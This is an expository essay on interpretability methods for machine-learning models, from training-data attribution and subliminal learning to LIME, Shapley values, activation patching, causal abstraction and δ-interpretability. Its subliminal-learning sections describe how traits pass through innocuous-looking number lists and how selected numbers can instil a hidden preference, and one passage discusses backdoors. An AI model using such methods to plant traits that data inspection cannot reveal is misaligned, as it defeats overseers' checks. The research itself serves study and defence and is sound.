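Park and colleagues needed a common test to compare the methods' accuracy. Many researchers had looked at the training examples with the highest scores and judged whether they seemed relevant. Park and colleagues considered this subjective and unreliable, because a training image can resemble a test image without affecting the model's answer much.

Their alternative, the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), tests how well attribution scores predict the results of retraining. The lender would draw, say, 100 random halves of its records and train a model on each. For each half, it would also add up the attribution scores of the borrowers included to predict the applicant's score from that model. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual scores, averaged over many applicants. A value of 1 means that the two rankings agree completely,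 and 0 means that they are unrelated. Because only the order matters, a method can have a perfect LDS and still be wrong about how large the effects are.

The test requires training many models. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a typical set-up with 100 random halves and five small language models trained from scratch on each, or 500 models in all. Averaging over the five repetitions removes some of the chance in training, but *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) showed that much of it remains. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, chance in training caused 3.4 times as much variance in the output as the choice of training subset did. For two language tasks, the ratios were only 0.19 and 0.39. By the paper's formula for ordinary correlation, a flawless attribution method evaluated with five repetitions per subset would score only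 about 0.77 on CIFAR-10. Published scores from studies with different numbers of repetitions are therefore hard to compare. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two repetitions and correct for it. This reproduced the standard five-repetition score with between a half and a fifth as many training runs.

Adding up the scores can also give wrong predictions when examples work together, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) shows with a small example. Suppose that a model learns a skill only if its training data include group 1 or group 2, and also group 3 or group 4. The four groups are equally important, so a fair method gives each a quarter of the credit. The sums then predict the same result for training on groups 1 and 2 as for training on groups 1 and 3, but only the second model learns the skill. No set of four separate scores can express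 this rule as a sum.

### Accuracy and cost for recent models

Until 2025, the methods that needed little enough computation for large networks usually correlated only weakly or moderately with the results of retraining. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) greatly improved on this by computing the slope ∂*f*/∂*w*ᵢ exactly. The method works backwards through every step of the training run to calculate how each example's weight affected the updates and, through them, the output. It also fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so that the same data always produce the same model. This makes it possible to ask how a particular model would have turned out with different data, rather than how an average model would respond. A rejected applicant needs to know about the particular model because it is the only one that scored her.

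Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% portions of the training data and compared predicted with actual losses. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for the existing methods. They also fine-tuned (trained further) Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on examples of following instructions. There the correlation was 0.97, and the existing methods did no better than guessing. However, removing 1% is an easy test for a straight-line approximation, which might be less accurate if half the data were removed.

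In *Bergson*, a paper on an open-source software library, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) independently confirmed the gap. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text and checked four methods against 400 retrained models.

| Method | How it estimates influence | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Works back through the entire training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Divides the run into a few segments and approximates each | 0.387 |
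| EK-FAC | Applies an influence function to one saved model, with an approximate Hessian | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Does much the same with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC is accurate only when training is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures need changes to meet this condition. The analyst also needs a record of the training run. Developers of models such as Llama and Qwen release only the finished parameters, so outsiders can use MAGIC or SOURCE to study their own fine-tuning of these models but not the original training. Quirke and colleagues reduced MAGIC's computation so that it grows in proportion to the length of training, but their version uses more disk space. Each new question still requires another pass back through the run. With EK-FAC or TrackStar, an analyst can process the training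 data once, store the results and reuse them for many outputs, which may justify these methods' lower accuracy.

Quirke and colleagues also tried MAGIC on a model with seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens (words or parts of words), mostly from texts chosen to stand in for hazardous knowledge, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its answers to biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on those questions by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. This is good evidence that the selected tokens mattered. An LDS would also test the rest of the ranking, but retraining a model of that size hundreds of times is impractical.

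Retraining the largest models even once takes too much compute, so researchers use substitutes such as the *tail-patch score*. They train the finished model a little further on the examples that a method ranks highest and measure how much more likely the output becomes. *LoRIF* found that this score rose and fell with the LDS for nearly all the methods it compared. That comparison required models small enough to retrain, so the score's reliability for the largest models is an extrapolation.

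### Subliminal learning

Attribution is laborious, and people can learn a lot by simply reading the training data. A lender might notice, for example, that its records contain hardly any borrowers under 25. But experiments on language models have shown that data can also change a model in ways that no reader would anticipate. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect, which they called *subliminal learning*, in July 2025.

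Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with openly available models. They instructed one model, the *teacher*, to love a particular animal and then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They kept 10,000 replies that contained only numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the *student*, on these replies, without the instruction about the animal, and asked it about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each. The share of the student's answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% when the teacher was told to love wolves and the student kept its standard opening instruction, which gives its name and maker. The share reached 97.9% when the instruction called the student ChatGPT instead, both in fine-tuning and in the questions.

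These training data would pass any test of readable features because everyone understands three-digit numbers, but someone who read all 10,000 lists would find nothing about wolves.

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally failed to pass between models that began from different random parameters. They offered a theoretical reason: if the teacher and student start from the same parameters and the teacher has moved slightly away from them, then, under certain conditions, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves it in a similar direction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced much of this shared movement to the models' internal activity. The instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's activity in one consistent direction, and fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's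 activity in nearly the same direction. Removing that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers almost entirely prevented the preference from transferring. Different models represent concepts with different directions, which would explain why sharing a base model matters.

Later work has weakened the condition but not removed it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number lists from teachers that differed from them in various respects. They counted the students that named the target animal with higher probability than every control student, and measured how large the increase was among those students.

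| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The first four rows concern Pythia, a family of small research models. Traits therefore do transfer between unrelated models, but usually only slightly, although the preference rose by 61 points in one of the runs where both starting parameters and data order differed. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites other work in which traits transferred between models more readily because the teacher answered a broad range of questions instead of producing numbers. This is less surprising, since ordinary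 text can reflect a trait in more ways than numbers can.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the wording around the question. The 50.4% fell to 12.9% when they removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen during fine-tuning. But Tang and colleagues found transfer in a Pythia model after training all its parameters, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) adds that demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples. Subliminal learning seems fragile, and developers may not often encounter it by accident, but one clear case refutes the general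 claim that reading the data is sufficient.

### Finding what a reader would miss

Influence scores can detect effects of this kind. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher model. They took nearly 20,000 lists of numbers from an ordinary random number generator and estimated how much training on each number would raise or lower a small Llama model's tendency to name elephants as its favourite animal. They then trained a fresh copy on the same lists but excluded from its training targets the 27% of numbers estimated to lower that tendency most. The share of answers naming elephants rose from 17% to 80%. Excluding a random 27% made almost no difference, and excluding the numbers estimated to raise the tendency most brought the share close to zero.

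A person could not have identified the right numbers by reading them, because they had no connection with elephants until a particular model trained on them. Long and Paulo found that the most effective numbers differed between models, even between models that shared a training recipe but had different random starts. The model's stage of training also mattered. When they calculated the scores from the original Llama model instead of one that had already trained on the lists, excluding the numbers that pushed against elephants raised the share to only about 25–28%.

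An influence score therefore depends on both the training example and the model, since every term in the formula depends on the trained parameters. So the lender cannot reuse its borrowers' influence scores for its next model.

### Working definitions on the data axis

The lender needs a separate working definition for each meaning of interpretable data. For features, the object is the set of facts that the model uses, and the recipients are the loan officers. The lender could adapt the test from the study of 35 people by giving officers some raw application files and checking whether they can work out the value of each feature. An officer who passes knows what "debt ratio" refers to, but may not know whether a high one raises or lowers the score.

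An explanation based on training examples might identify which past borrowers' records contributed most to one loan refusal. It would be for the staff who maintain the records. To test it, they could remove the 1% of records that supposedly lowered the applicant's score most, retrain the model several times and check whether her score rises more than it does after removing a random 1%. If it does, those records helped to cause the refusal, and the staff have good reason to check them for errors first.

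They would still not know what the model had learned from those records. Suppose the most influential borrowers had all missed payments and recently moved house, as the applicant had. The model might be penalising missed payments, house moves or the combination, and the influence scores could be the same in each case. To find out which, the lender has to change one of those facts in her application and rerun the model, or examine what the model computes.

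## Model: behaviour seen from outside and mechanism seen from inside

If the lender's model is simple enough, someone can tell by reading it whether it penalises missed payments, house moves or the combination of the two. Otherwise the lender has to experiment with the model to find out.

### Models that people can read

Lipton distinguished three ways in which a model can be transparent. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through the whole calculation, from input to prediction, in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will arrive at a single solution, even on unseen data, but nobody can guarantee this for a modern neural network.

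Lipton was referring to simulatability when he said that large trees and weighted sums can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A tree can be simulatable in one sense but not in another, because its size grows much faster than the time needed to use it. A balanced tree with 4,096 endpoints needs only 12 yes-or-no questions to score one applicant, but nobody could hold the entire tree in mind.

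Decomposability can fail even in a small linear model. In Lipton's example of a flu risk model, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. If the people most at risk are also the most likely to get vaccinated, vaccination can look harmful unless the model includes those features. The weight on house moves in the lender's model could change sign in the same way if its developers added the applicant's age. The weight correctly describes the model's arithmetic, but readers can easily mistake it for a fact about people who move house.

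A logistic regression with hundreds of features may be algorithmically transparent without being simulatable. Someone who calls it transparent should say which kind of transparency they mean, since a proof that training converges does not help a loan officer follow one decision.

### LIME

Now suppose the lender's model is a neural network that nobody can read. The applicant has missed payments and recently moved house, and her score is 0.31. An analyst changes those two facts, leaves the rest of the application alone, and reruns the model after each change.

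| | Has not moved | Recently moved |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Missed payments | 0.55 | 0.31 |

Moving house lowers the model's output by 0.02 for someone with no missed payments and by 0.24 for someone with missed payments, so the model mainly penalises the combination. This table is already a good explanation, but a table for 30 yes-or-no facts would have over a billion entries. Feature attribution methods reduce such a table to one number per feature.

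LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, does this by fitting a simple model to the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single case. The analyst makes many altered copies of the application and gets the model's score for each. She gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original. Then she looks for a weighted sum of features, *g*, that reproduces the model's scores, *f*, by minimising

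Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + a penalty for using many features

where *z* runs over the copies and π(*z*) is the weight of each copy. The coefficients of *g* are the LIME scores.

Suppose there are only two facts, missed payments and a house move, and each altered fact cuts a copy's weight to a quarter. The original then has a weight of 1, the two copies with one change have 1/4 each, and the copy with both changes has 1/16. Without the penalty, the best fit gives missed payments a score of −0.43 and the house move −0.20. If all four versions counted equally, the scores would be −0.36 and −0.13.

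Both pairs are correct. A LIME score is the slope of the best-fitting simple model within a neighbourhood. The analyst chooses how wide that neighbourhood is, and nothing in the lender's network determines the right width. LIME also usually draws its altered copies at random, so a second run can give slightly different scores.

### Shapley values

The other common approach comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each one adds. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied this idea to a model's features in SHAP. Data Shapley applies it to training examples.

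The analyst starts from a comparison case, such as a borrower with no missed payments and no recent move. She switches the features one at a time to the applicant's values and records how much the score changes at each step. The change depends on the order, so she averages over every possible order. For *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ over sets *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

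Here *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest come from the comparison data. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

The example has two possible orders. The house move changes the score by −0.02 if it comes first and by −0.24 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.13. The missed payments change the score by −0.25 if they come first and by −0.47 if they come second, so their Shapley value is −0.36. The two values add up to −0.49, which is the difference between the applicant's score of 0.31 and the comparison borrower's 0.80. Shapley values always add up to this difference, whereas LIME scores generally don't.

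The values depend heavily on the comparison. Suppose the analyst instead compares the applicant with a borrower who has missed payments but has not moved, and scores 0.55. Missed payments now have a value of 0, because both people have them, and the house move has a value of −0.24. The model is the same, but the analyst is now asking why this applicant scored lower than another borrower with missed payments. In practice, analysts usually average over a background sample of many borrowers, so their choice of sample is part of the question they are asking.

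They also have to decide how to fill in the features outside *S*. One option is to draw them from the background sample, ignoring the applicant's other facts, which can create impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The other is to draw them only from borrowers who resemble her on the features in *S*. That avoids impossible people, but it can give a score to a feature the model ignores. If the network never uses postcode but postcode predicts income, knowing her postcode still changes the expected output.

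A Shapley value of −0.13 for the house move therefore means that switching this fact to the applicant's value lowers the score by 0.13 on average, across all orders and against a stated comparison. The table shows that she would have scored 0.24 higher, not 0.13, if she had not moved. The Shapley value also doesn't answer the lender's original question, because a model that took off 0.13 for every house move and 0.36 for any missed payments, with no special penalty for the combination, would give this applicant the same Shapley values. LIME and SHAP may also disagree without either being wrong about the model, because they measure different things.

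### Activation patching

Reruns and attribution scores of this kind use only inputs and outputs. Two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same Shapley values, even if they compute that output differently. This difference often doesn't matter to a lender. But nobody can try every input, and a model may have a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, doubt that testing from outside is enough to audit a model for backdoors. They also acknowledge that most methods for looking inside need direct access to the model's parameters and internal activity, which companies often keep private.

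The basic experiment on a network's internals is *activation patching*. It replaces some of the network's *activations*, the numbers its parts compute while processing an input, with those computed on a different input. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, uses the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should continue with "Mary". A typical experiment has three runs.

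1. In the *clean* run, the analyst feeds in the sentence and saves all the activations. Suppose that the model scores "Mary" 3 points above "John".
2. In the *corrupted* run, she changes the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". "Mary" is now 3 points behind.
3. In the *restored* run, she feeds in the corrupted sentence again but overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run. If "Mary" is now 1.5 points ahead, the component has restored 4.5 of the 6 points lost, or 75%.

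The result shows that this component's activation carries information that can push the answer back towards "Mary", but not that the model needs the component. To test that, the analyst puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and measures the damage. The two tests can give different results, for example when two components do the same job. Restoring either one may bring back the right answer, but damaging either one changes little because the other still works. For the same reason, two near-identical borrowers looked unimportant in leave-one-out retraining.

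The choice of corrupted sentence matters as much as the choice of background sample does for Shapley values. Mueller and colleagues point out that replacing a name with a random one, instead of swapping Mary and John, tests whether the model ranks the correct name above the random one. The components that distinguish Mary from a random name may not be the ones that identify who received the apple.

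By patching many components, researchers can assemble a *circuit*, a part of the network that is supposed to carry out the task. To check it, they replace the activations outside the circuit with corrupted ones and see how much of the model's behaviour survives. If *m* is the model's preference for one answer over the other, Mueller and colleagues define the circuit's faithfulness as

(*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

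where "nothing" means that every component has been patched. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference.

### Causal abstraction

A circuit shows where a computation happens, but an engineer may also want to know what the computation is. Under *causal abstraction*, a simple algorithm counts as a description of the network if swapping matched internal values in both changes their outputs in the same way.

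Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with the hypothesis that a language model adds two-digit numbers as schoolchildren do, carrying a one when the last digits add up to ten or more. In 17 + 25, the last digits make 12, so the algorithm carries a one and gets 42. In 30 + 47, it carries nothing. If someone replaces the first sum's carry value with the second's, the algorithm adds 1 + 2 + 0 in the tens column and outputs 32.

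The researcher then makes the same swap in the network. While the model processes 30 + 47, she records the activations that supposedly hold the carried digit. She inserts them while the model processes 17 + 25. If the model also answers 32, which is not the correct answer to either problem, the hypothesis has passed one test. The proportion of such swaps in which the two outputs agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

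Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the general condition as

τ(Run(*L* with intervention *i*)) = Run(*H* with intervention ω(*i*))

where *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates interventions. The equation resembles Barbiero and colleagues' inference equivariance, but it has to hold when somebody tampers with the inside of the model as well as when the model runs normally.

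The carried digit need not be stored in any single neuron. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, for instance whether the objects within each pair matched. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Researchers could not find sets of neurons that corresponded to these steps, but they found a good correspondence after rotating the coordinates of a layer. In the rotated coordinates, a quantity that had been spread over many neurons had its own directions. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) automates this by training a rotation so that as many swaps as possible give the answers the algorithm predicts.

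### MIB's comparison of internal methods

Until recently, researchers mostly tested each new method for studying a model's internals on tasks they chose themselves. MIB compared methods on four main tasks, using four language models and a small model built to contain a known circuit. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables, such as the carried digit in an addition problem.

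For circuits, the main measure is the average distance between the circuit's faithfulness and 1 across a range of circuit sizes, so 0 is best. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, randomly chosen circuits scored 0.75, and exact patching, which patches every connection individually, scored 0.02. A much faster method that estimates the effects of patching from gradients scored 0.03. But in the small Qwen model, the estimate scored 0.02 and exact patching scored 0.49. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is partly because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also measures each connection separately, which may be a poor guide to the effect of patching many at once. On the harder science questions, even the best circuits scored 0.18.

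The correct circuit is known in the model where it was planted, so the methods can be scored against it. The score is the probability that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5. The best method scored 0.81, and exact patching scored 0.28.

For variables, MIB reports the percentage of swaps that gave the predicted answer. The table shows the average across layers, with the best layer in brackets.

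| Method | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice list (Gemma-2) | Carried digit (Llama-3.1) | A city's continent (Llama-3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (84) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
| Entire activation | 44 (77) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) |

A sparse autoencoder represents activations as combinations of features from a long list, with only a few active at once. In this comparison, these features did worse than neurons, although researchers had hoped they would match human concepts better. DAS came first, which is unsurprising because it is the only one of the four methods that builds its features to fit the proposed algorithm.

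Llama-3.1 answered 96% of the addition problems correctly, but none of the methods found good evidence that it carries digits. It may add in some other way, or it may represent the carried digit in a form that these methods miss. The experiment alone can't determine which, because a low score can result from either the wrong algorithm or an inadequate method.

Entrants in a later competition that used MIB improved on these baselines. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods helped them find circuits, and non-linear methods substantially improved the search for variables.

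### AxBench and the case for prompting

If researchers have found where a model represents a concept, they should be able to use that representation. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma-2. One task was to detect whether a text involved a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The other was *steering*, or making the model bring the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions.

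A second language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. For each method that changes activations, Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to choose the best intervention strength for each concept and the other half to measure the result.

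| Method | What it does | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks the model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tunes an edit to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added parameters | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
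| Sparse autoencoder | Uses the feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Trains a classifier on the activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was the best way to steer, and fine-tuning came next. The line between fine-tuning and interpretability is blurred, though. Orgad and colleagues note that interpretability findings inspired the family of methods that includes LoReFT. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, beat LoRA in one of the four settings and nearly equalled it in another.

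The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but nearly useless for steering. Accurate detection is therefore weak evidence about mechanism, because the model may not act on the information that a classifier can read from its activations, or at least the classifier's direction may not work well for steering the model.

These results count decisively against internal methods for a developer who only wants a model to mention bridges, and Krishnan's advice to pursue the aim directly applies in that case. But a successful prompt provides no information about how the model carries out the request, so AxBench doesn't rank the methods as explanations. Wu and colleagues also warned that the sparse autoencoder did poorly partly because of its labels, which a language model had written and which often described particular words instead of broader ideas.

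### Changes in 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up the point about labels by matching sparse autoencoder features to the tags, such as "baseball", that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On several of the sites' topics, steering with the relabelled features worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Randomly chosen features with their old labels still did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported, so much of the original failure seems to have come from the labels.

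Prompting remained ahead of sparse autoencoders, so the subtitle's claim that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines is too strong as a verdict on AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen also used different layers and concepts from those in AxBench, and prompting scored higher with their new, simpler labels. Their procedure kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so the result shows what good features can do, but not whether a good feature exists for any given concept. They call feature steering "controlled damage" to a model and recommend it for research more than for products.

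They also found evidence that supports the features as explanations. When they stopped selecting features by their effect on the model's output and relied on the match with the tags, steering hardly got worse. Features chosen because they correlated with a topic in the data also influenced what the model wrote about, which the linear probe's result in AxBench gave little reason to expect.

Generalising from the two benchmarks, Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by whether it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, and whether its results beat prompting and fine-tuning. At a 2025 workshop devoted to this aim, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough. The proposed standard is useful for judging claims of practical benefit but less suitable for testing whether an explanation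 is true, because a false account of a mechanism can still lead to an intervention that works.

### Several mechanisms that pass the same tests

Several different accounts of a mechanism might all pass every available test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such rival accounts in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. It could check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if only the first condition holds. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either condition holds. When both inputs are 1, both checks give yes in the first algorithm and no in the second, so the two algorithms describe different computations inside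 the network.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that perfectly reproduced the behaviour of a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Each circuit could be read as logic gates in an average of 535.8 consistent ways. They then tested two candidate algorithms by swapping internal values and found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

The problem was worse in larger networks, with the median number of circuit readings rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

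These counts include some explanations that many people would not consider rivals. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, but the network could simply be doing the same work twice. The perfect mappings for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss. The networks are also tiny. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ, though they reasonably ask anyone who thinks so to show why. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

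They discuss several replies. One is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation, and it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different account because it uses one more neuron. Another is to add stricter tests, such as requiring a reason for every component the explanation leaves out. A third is to accept that there are many explanations, provided that they predict the model's behaviour and let people control it. Physicists similarly use either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results.

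The last reply is the most convincing for practical purposes, but its strength depends on what the explanation is used for. An engineer doesn't need to choose between the surviving explanations if they all predict that a planned change to the model will work, but she does if she wants to remove a component and they disagree about where the computation happens.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

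A second objection concerns the translation between network and algorithm. Causal abstraction doesn't require this translation to be a rotation, and some evidence suggests that networks represent certain things in more complicated ways. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible translation is allowed, essentially any algorithm for a task counts as a description of any network that performs it.

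The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, that each layer can be set to produce any output, that the algorithm's steps can be fitted to the order of the layers, and that the network solves the task. Roughly, a complicated enough translation can then itself run the algorithm by recovering the whole input from a layer, calculating the algorithm's variables, and setting activations so that the network gives the required answer.

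Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations. On a version of the Mary-and-John task, a non-linear translation reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random parameters. These models were untrained and could not do the task, so the proof's last assumption did not hold. High scores from non-linear methods, such as those in the competition based on MIB, are therefore hard to interpret. The methods may have found variables that rotations miss, or they may have computed part of the answer themselves.

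However, when Sutter and colleagues trained the translations on one set of names and tested them on another, accuracy was low. They accept that the proof describes an extreme form of overfitting and say that generalisation should be crucial in judging such claims. MIB already partly guards against this, since its private test for the task contains names and objects that are absent from the public data.

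Philosophers met the same difficulty when they asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. An early answer required only some mapping between the system's states and the computation's, and critics showed that this was too easy to satisfy. Geiger and colleagues therefore say that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a stated class of mappings. This makes the requirement harder to satisfy trivially, but someone still has to choose the class and justify the choice.

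Researchers usually allow only linear translations, but *Parasite Features* (2026) suggests that this isn't completely safe. It shows that some linear translations can link causally unrelated features and so imitate a variable that the researcher was looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations can instead miss meaningful representations in tasks that need a more flexible translation.

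*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if an algorithm and a network match under every corresponding intervention, this does not settle where the network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is technically an interpretation of itself, which is perfectly faithful but not very useful. A test of agreement must therefore also require the description to be simpler than the thing it describes.

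### Stating a claim so that someone can check it

"We understand the model" is too vague for any of these tests. The lender could start with the behavioural claim that, among applicants with missed payments, a recent house move lowers the score by at least 0.2 if all else is equal. This specifies the inputs, the comparison and the size of the effect. An analyst can check it without looking inside the network, by taking several hundred new applications, changing only the house move, and counting how often the claim holds.

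A claim about mechanism needs more. Suppose that an engineer thinks the network computes an internal signal for "missed payments and recently moved" and uses it to lower the score. She has to write down the full algorithm, for example

score = 0.80 − 0.25 (if missed payments) − 0.02 (if moved) − 0.22 (if both)

and say which layer holds the signal for "both" and what kind of translation she will allow, such as a rotation. The algorithm then makes a prediction that no table of inputs and outputs could test. If she replaces only that signal in the rejected applicant's run with its value from someone who has not moved, the score should rise from 0.31 to 0.53. None of the four versions of the application gives 0.53, because changing the application to remove the combination also removes the missed payments or the move.

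She should fit the translation on some applicants and test it on others, then repeat this on a network with random parameters, where it ought to fail. She should also test at least one rival algorithm that gives the same four scores. If the rival does equally well, she has learned that the network behaves as though it had such a signal, but not that this is the only correct account of how it works. Even a successful result would be about the network alone. She would need a separate experiment to find out whether telling a loan officer about the combined penalty helps him predict the next decision.

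## Information: measuring what an explanation adds for its recipient

That experiment would compare the officer's predictions before and after he hears about the penalty. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues based a general definition of interpretability on this kind of comparison in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (2017), and extended it in *TIP* (2018). A *procedure* passes information to a recipient, which they call the *target model* even if it is a person. They compare the procedure to a teacher and the recipient to a student, whose parent judges the teacher by testing the student before and after a lesson.

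### δ-interpretability

To apply the definition, one first has to choose a recipient, a measure of error and a *target distribution*, which is the range of cases on which errors count. For a global explanation of the lender's model, the distribution might cover all future applicants. For a local one, it could give most weight to applicants who resemble a particular person. A procedure is then *δ-interpretable* if

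error after ≤ δ × error before

where both errors are averages over the target distribution. If a recipient's error falls from 20% to 10%, δ is 0.5. The procedure also satisfies the inequality for any larger δ, so the value to quote is the smallest one that works. A δ of 1 means that the information made no difference. Above 1, it made the recipient worse, and Dhurandhar and colleagues call such a teacher "interpretable but bad".

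The recipient must also stay in the same *hypothesis class*, the set of forms it could have taken at the start. If the recipient is a weighted sum of ten features, a procedure may change the weights or drop features, but it may not turn the sum into a neural network. Otherwise, one could "explain" a network to a simple model by replacing the simple model with the network. The rule also means that information counts only if the recipient can use it. A plain weighted sum cannot represent an extra penalty for missed payments combined with a house move, so information about that penalty would not help it much, though it might help an officer.

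Dhurandhar and colleagues insist on improvement at some task because otherwise, they argue, one could call anything an explanation of anything else.

They added a second number, γ, for robustness. It concerns the gap between the recipient's error on ordinary cases and its error on altered ones, such as images with slight distortions or data with some wrong labels. A procedure is *(δ, γ)-interpretable* if it meets the first condition and also

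gap after ≤ γ × gap before

One simulation used a more flexible classifier to improve a linear one. The linear classifier's accuracy rose from 76.6% to 78.2% on the ordinary test and from 71.0% to 72.2% with a tenth of the labels flipped. The gap between the two accuracies grew from 5.6 to 6.0 points, which gives a γ of 1.07. Because γ measures only this gap, the classifier counts as less robust even though it improved on both tests.

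### The published values

The 2017 paper applied the definition to five existing methods.

| Information | Recipient | What counts as error | Error before and after | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 additional diagnosis features | Linear model of medical costs | Average error relative to the mean cost | 103.64% → 95.83% | 0.925 |
| Typical images chosen by MMD-critic | Classifier of handwritten digits | Misread digits | Not given | 0.24 |
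| Features chosen by LIME | Sparse logistic regression on book reviews | Important features missed | 82.6% → 7.9% | 0.1 |
| Defensive distillation | Neural network that reads digits | Misread digits | Not given | 1.27 |
| A list of at most four rules | Engineer in a chip factory | Wafers outside specification | 20% → 19% | 0.95 |

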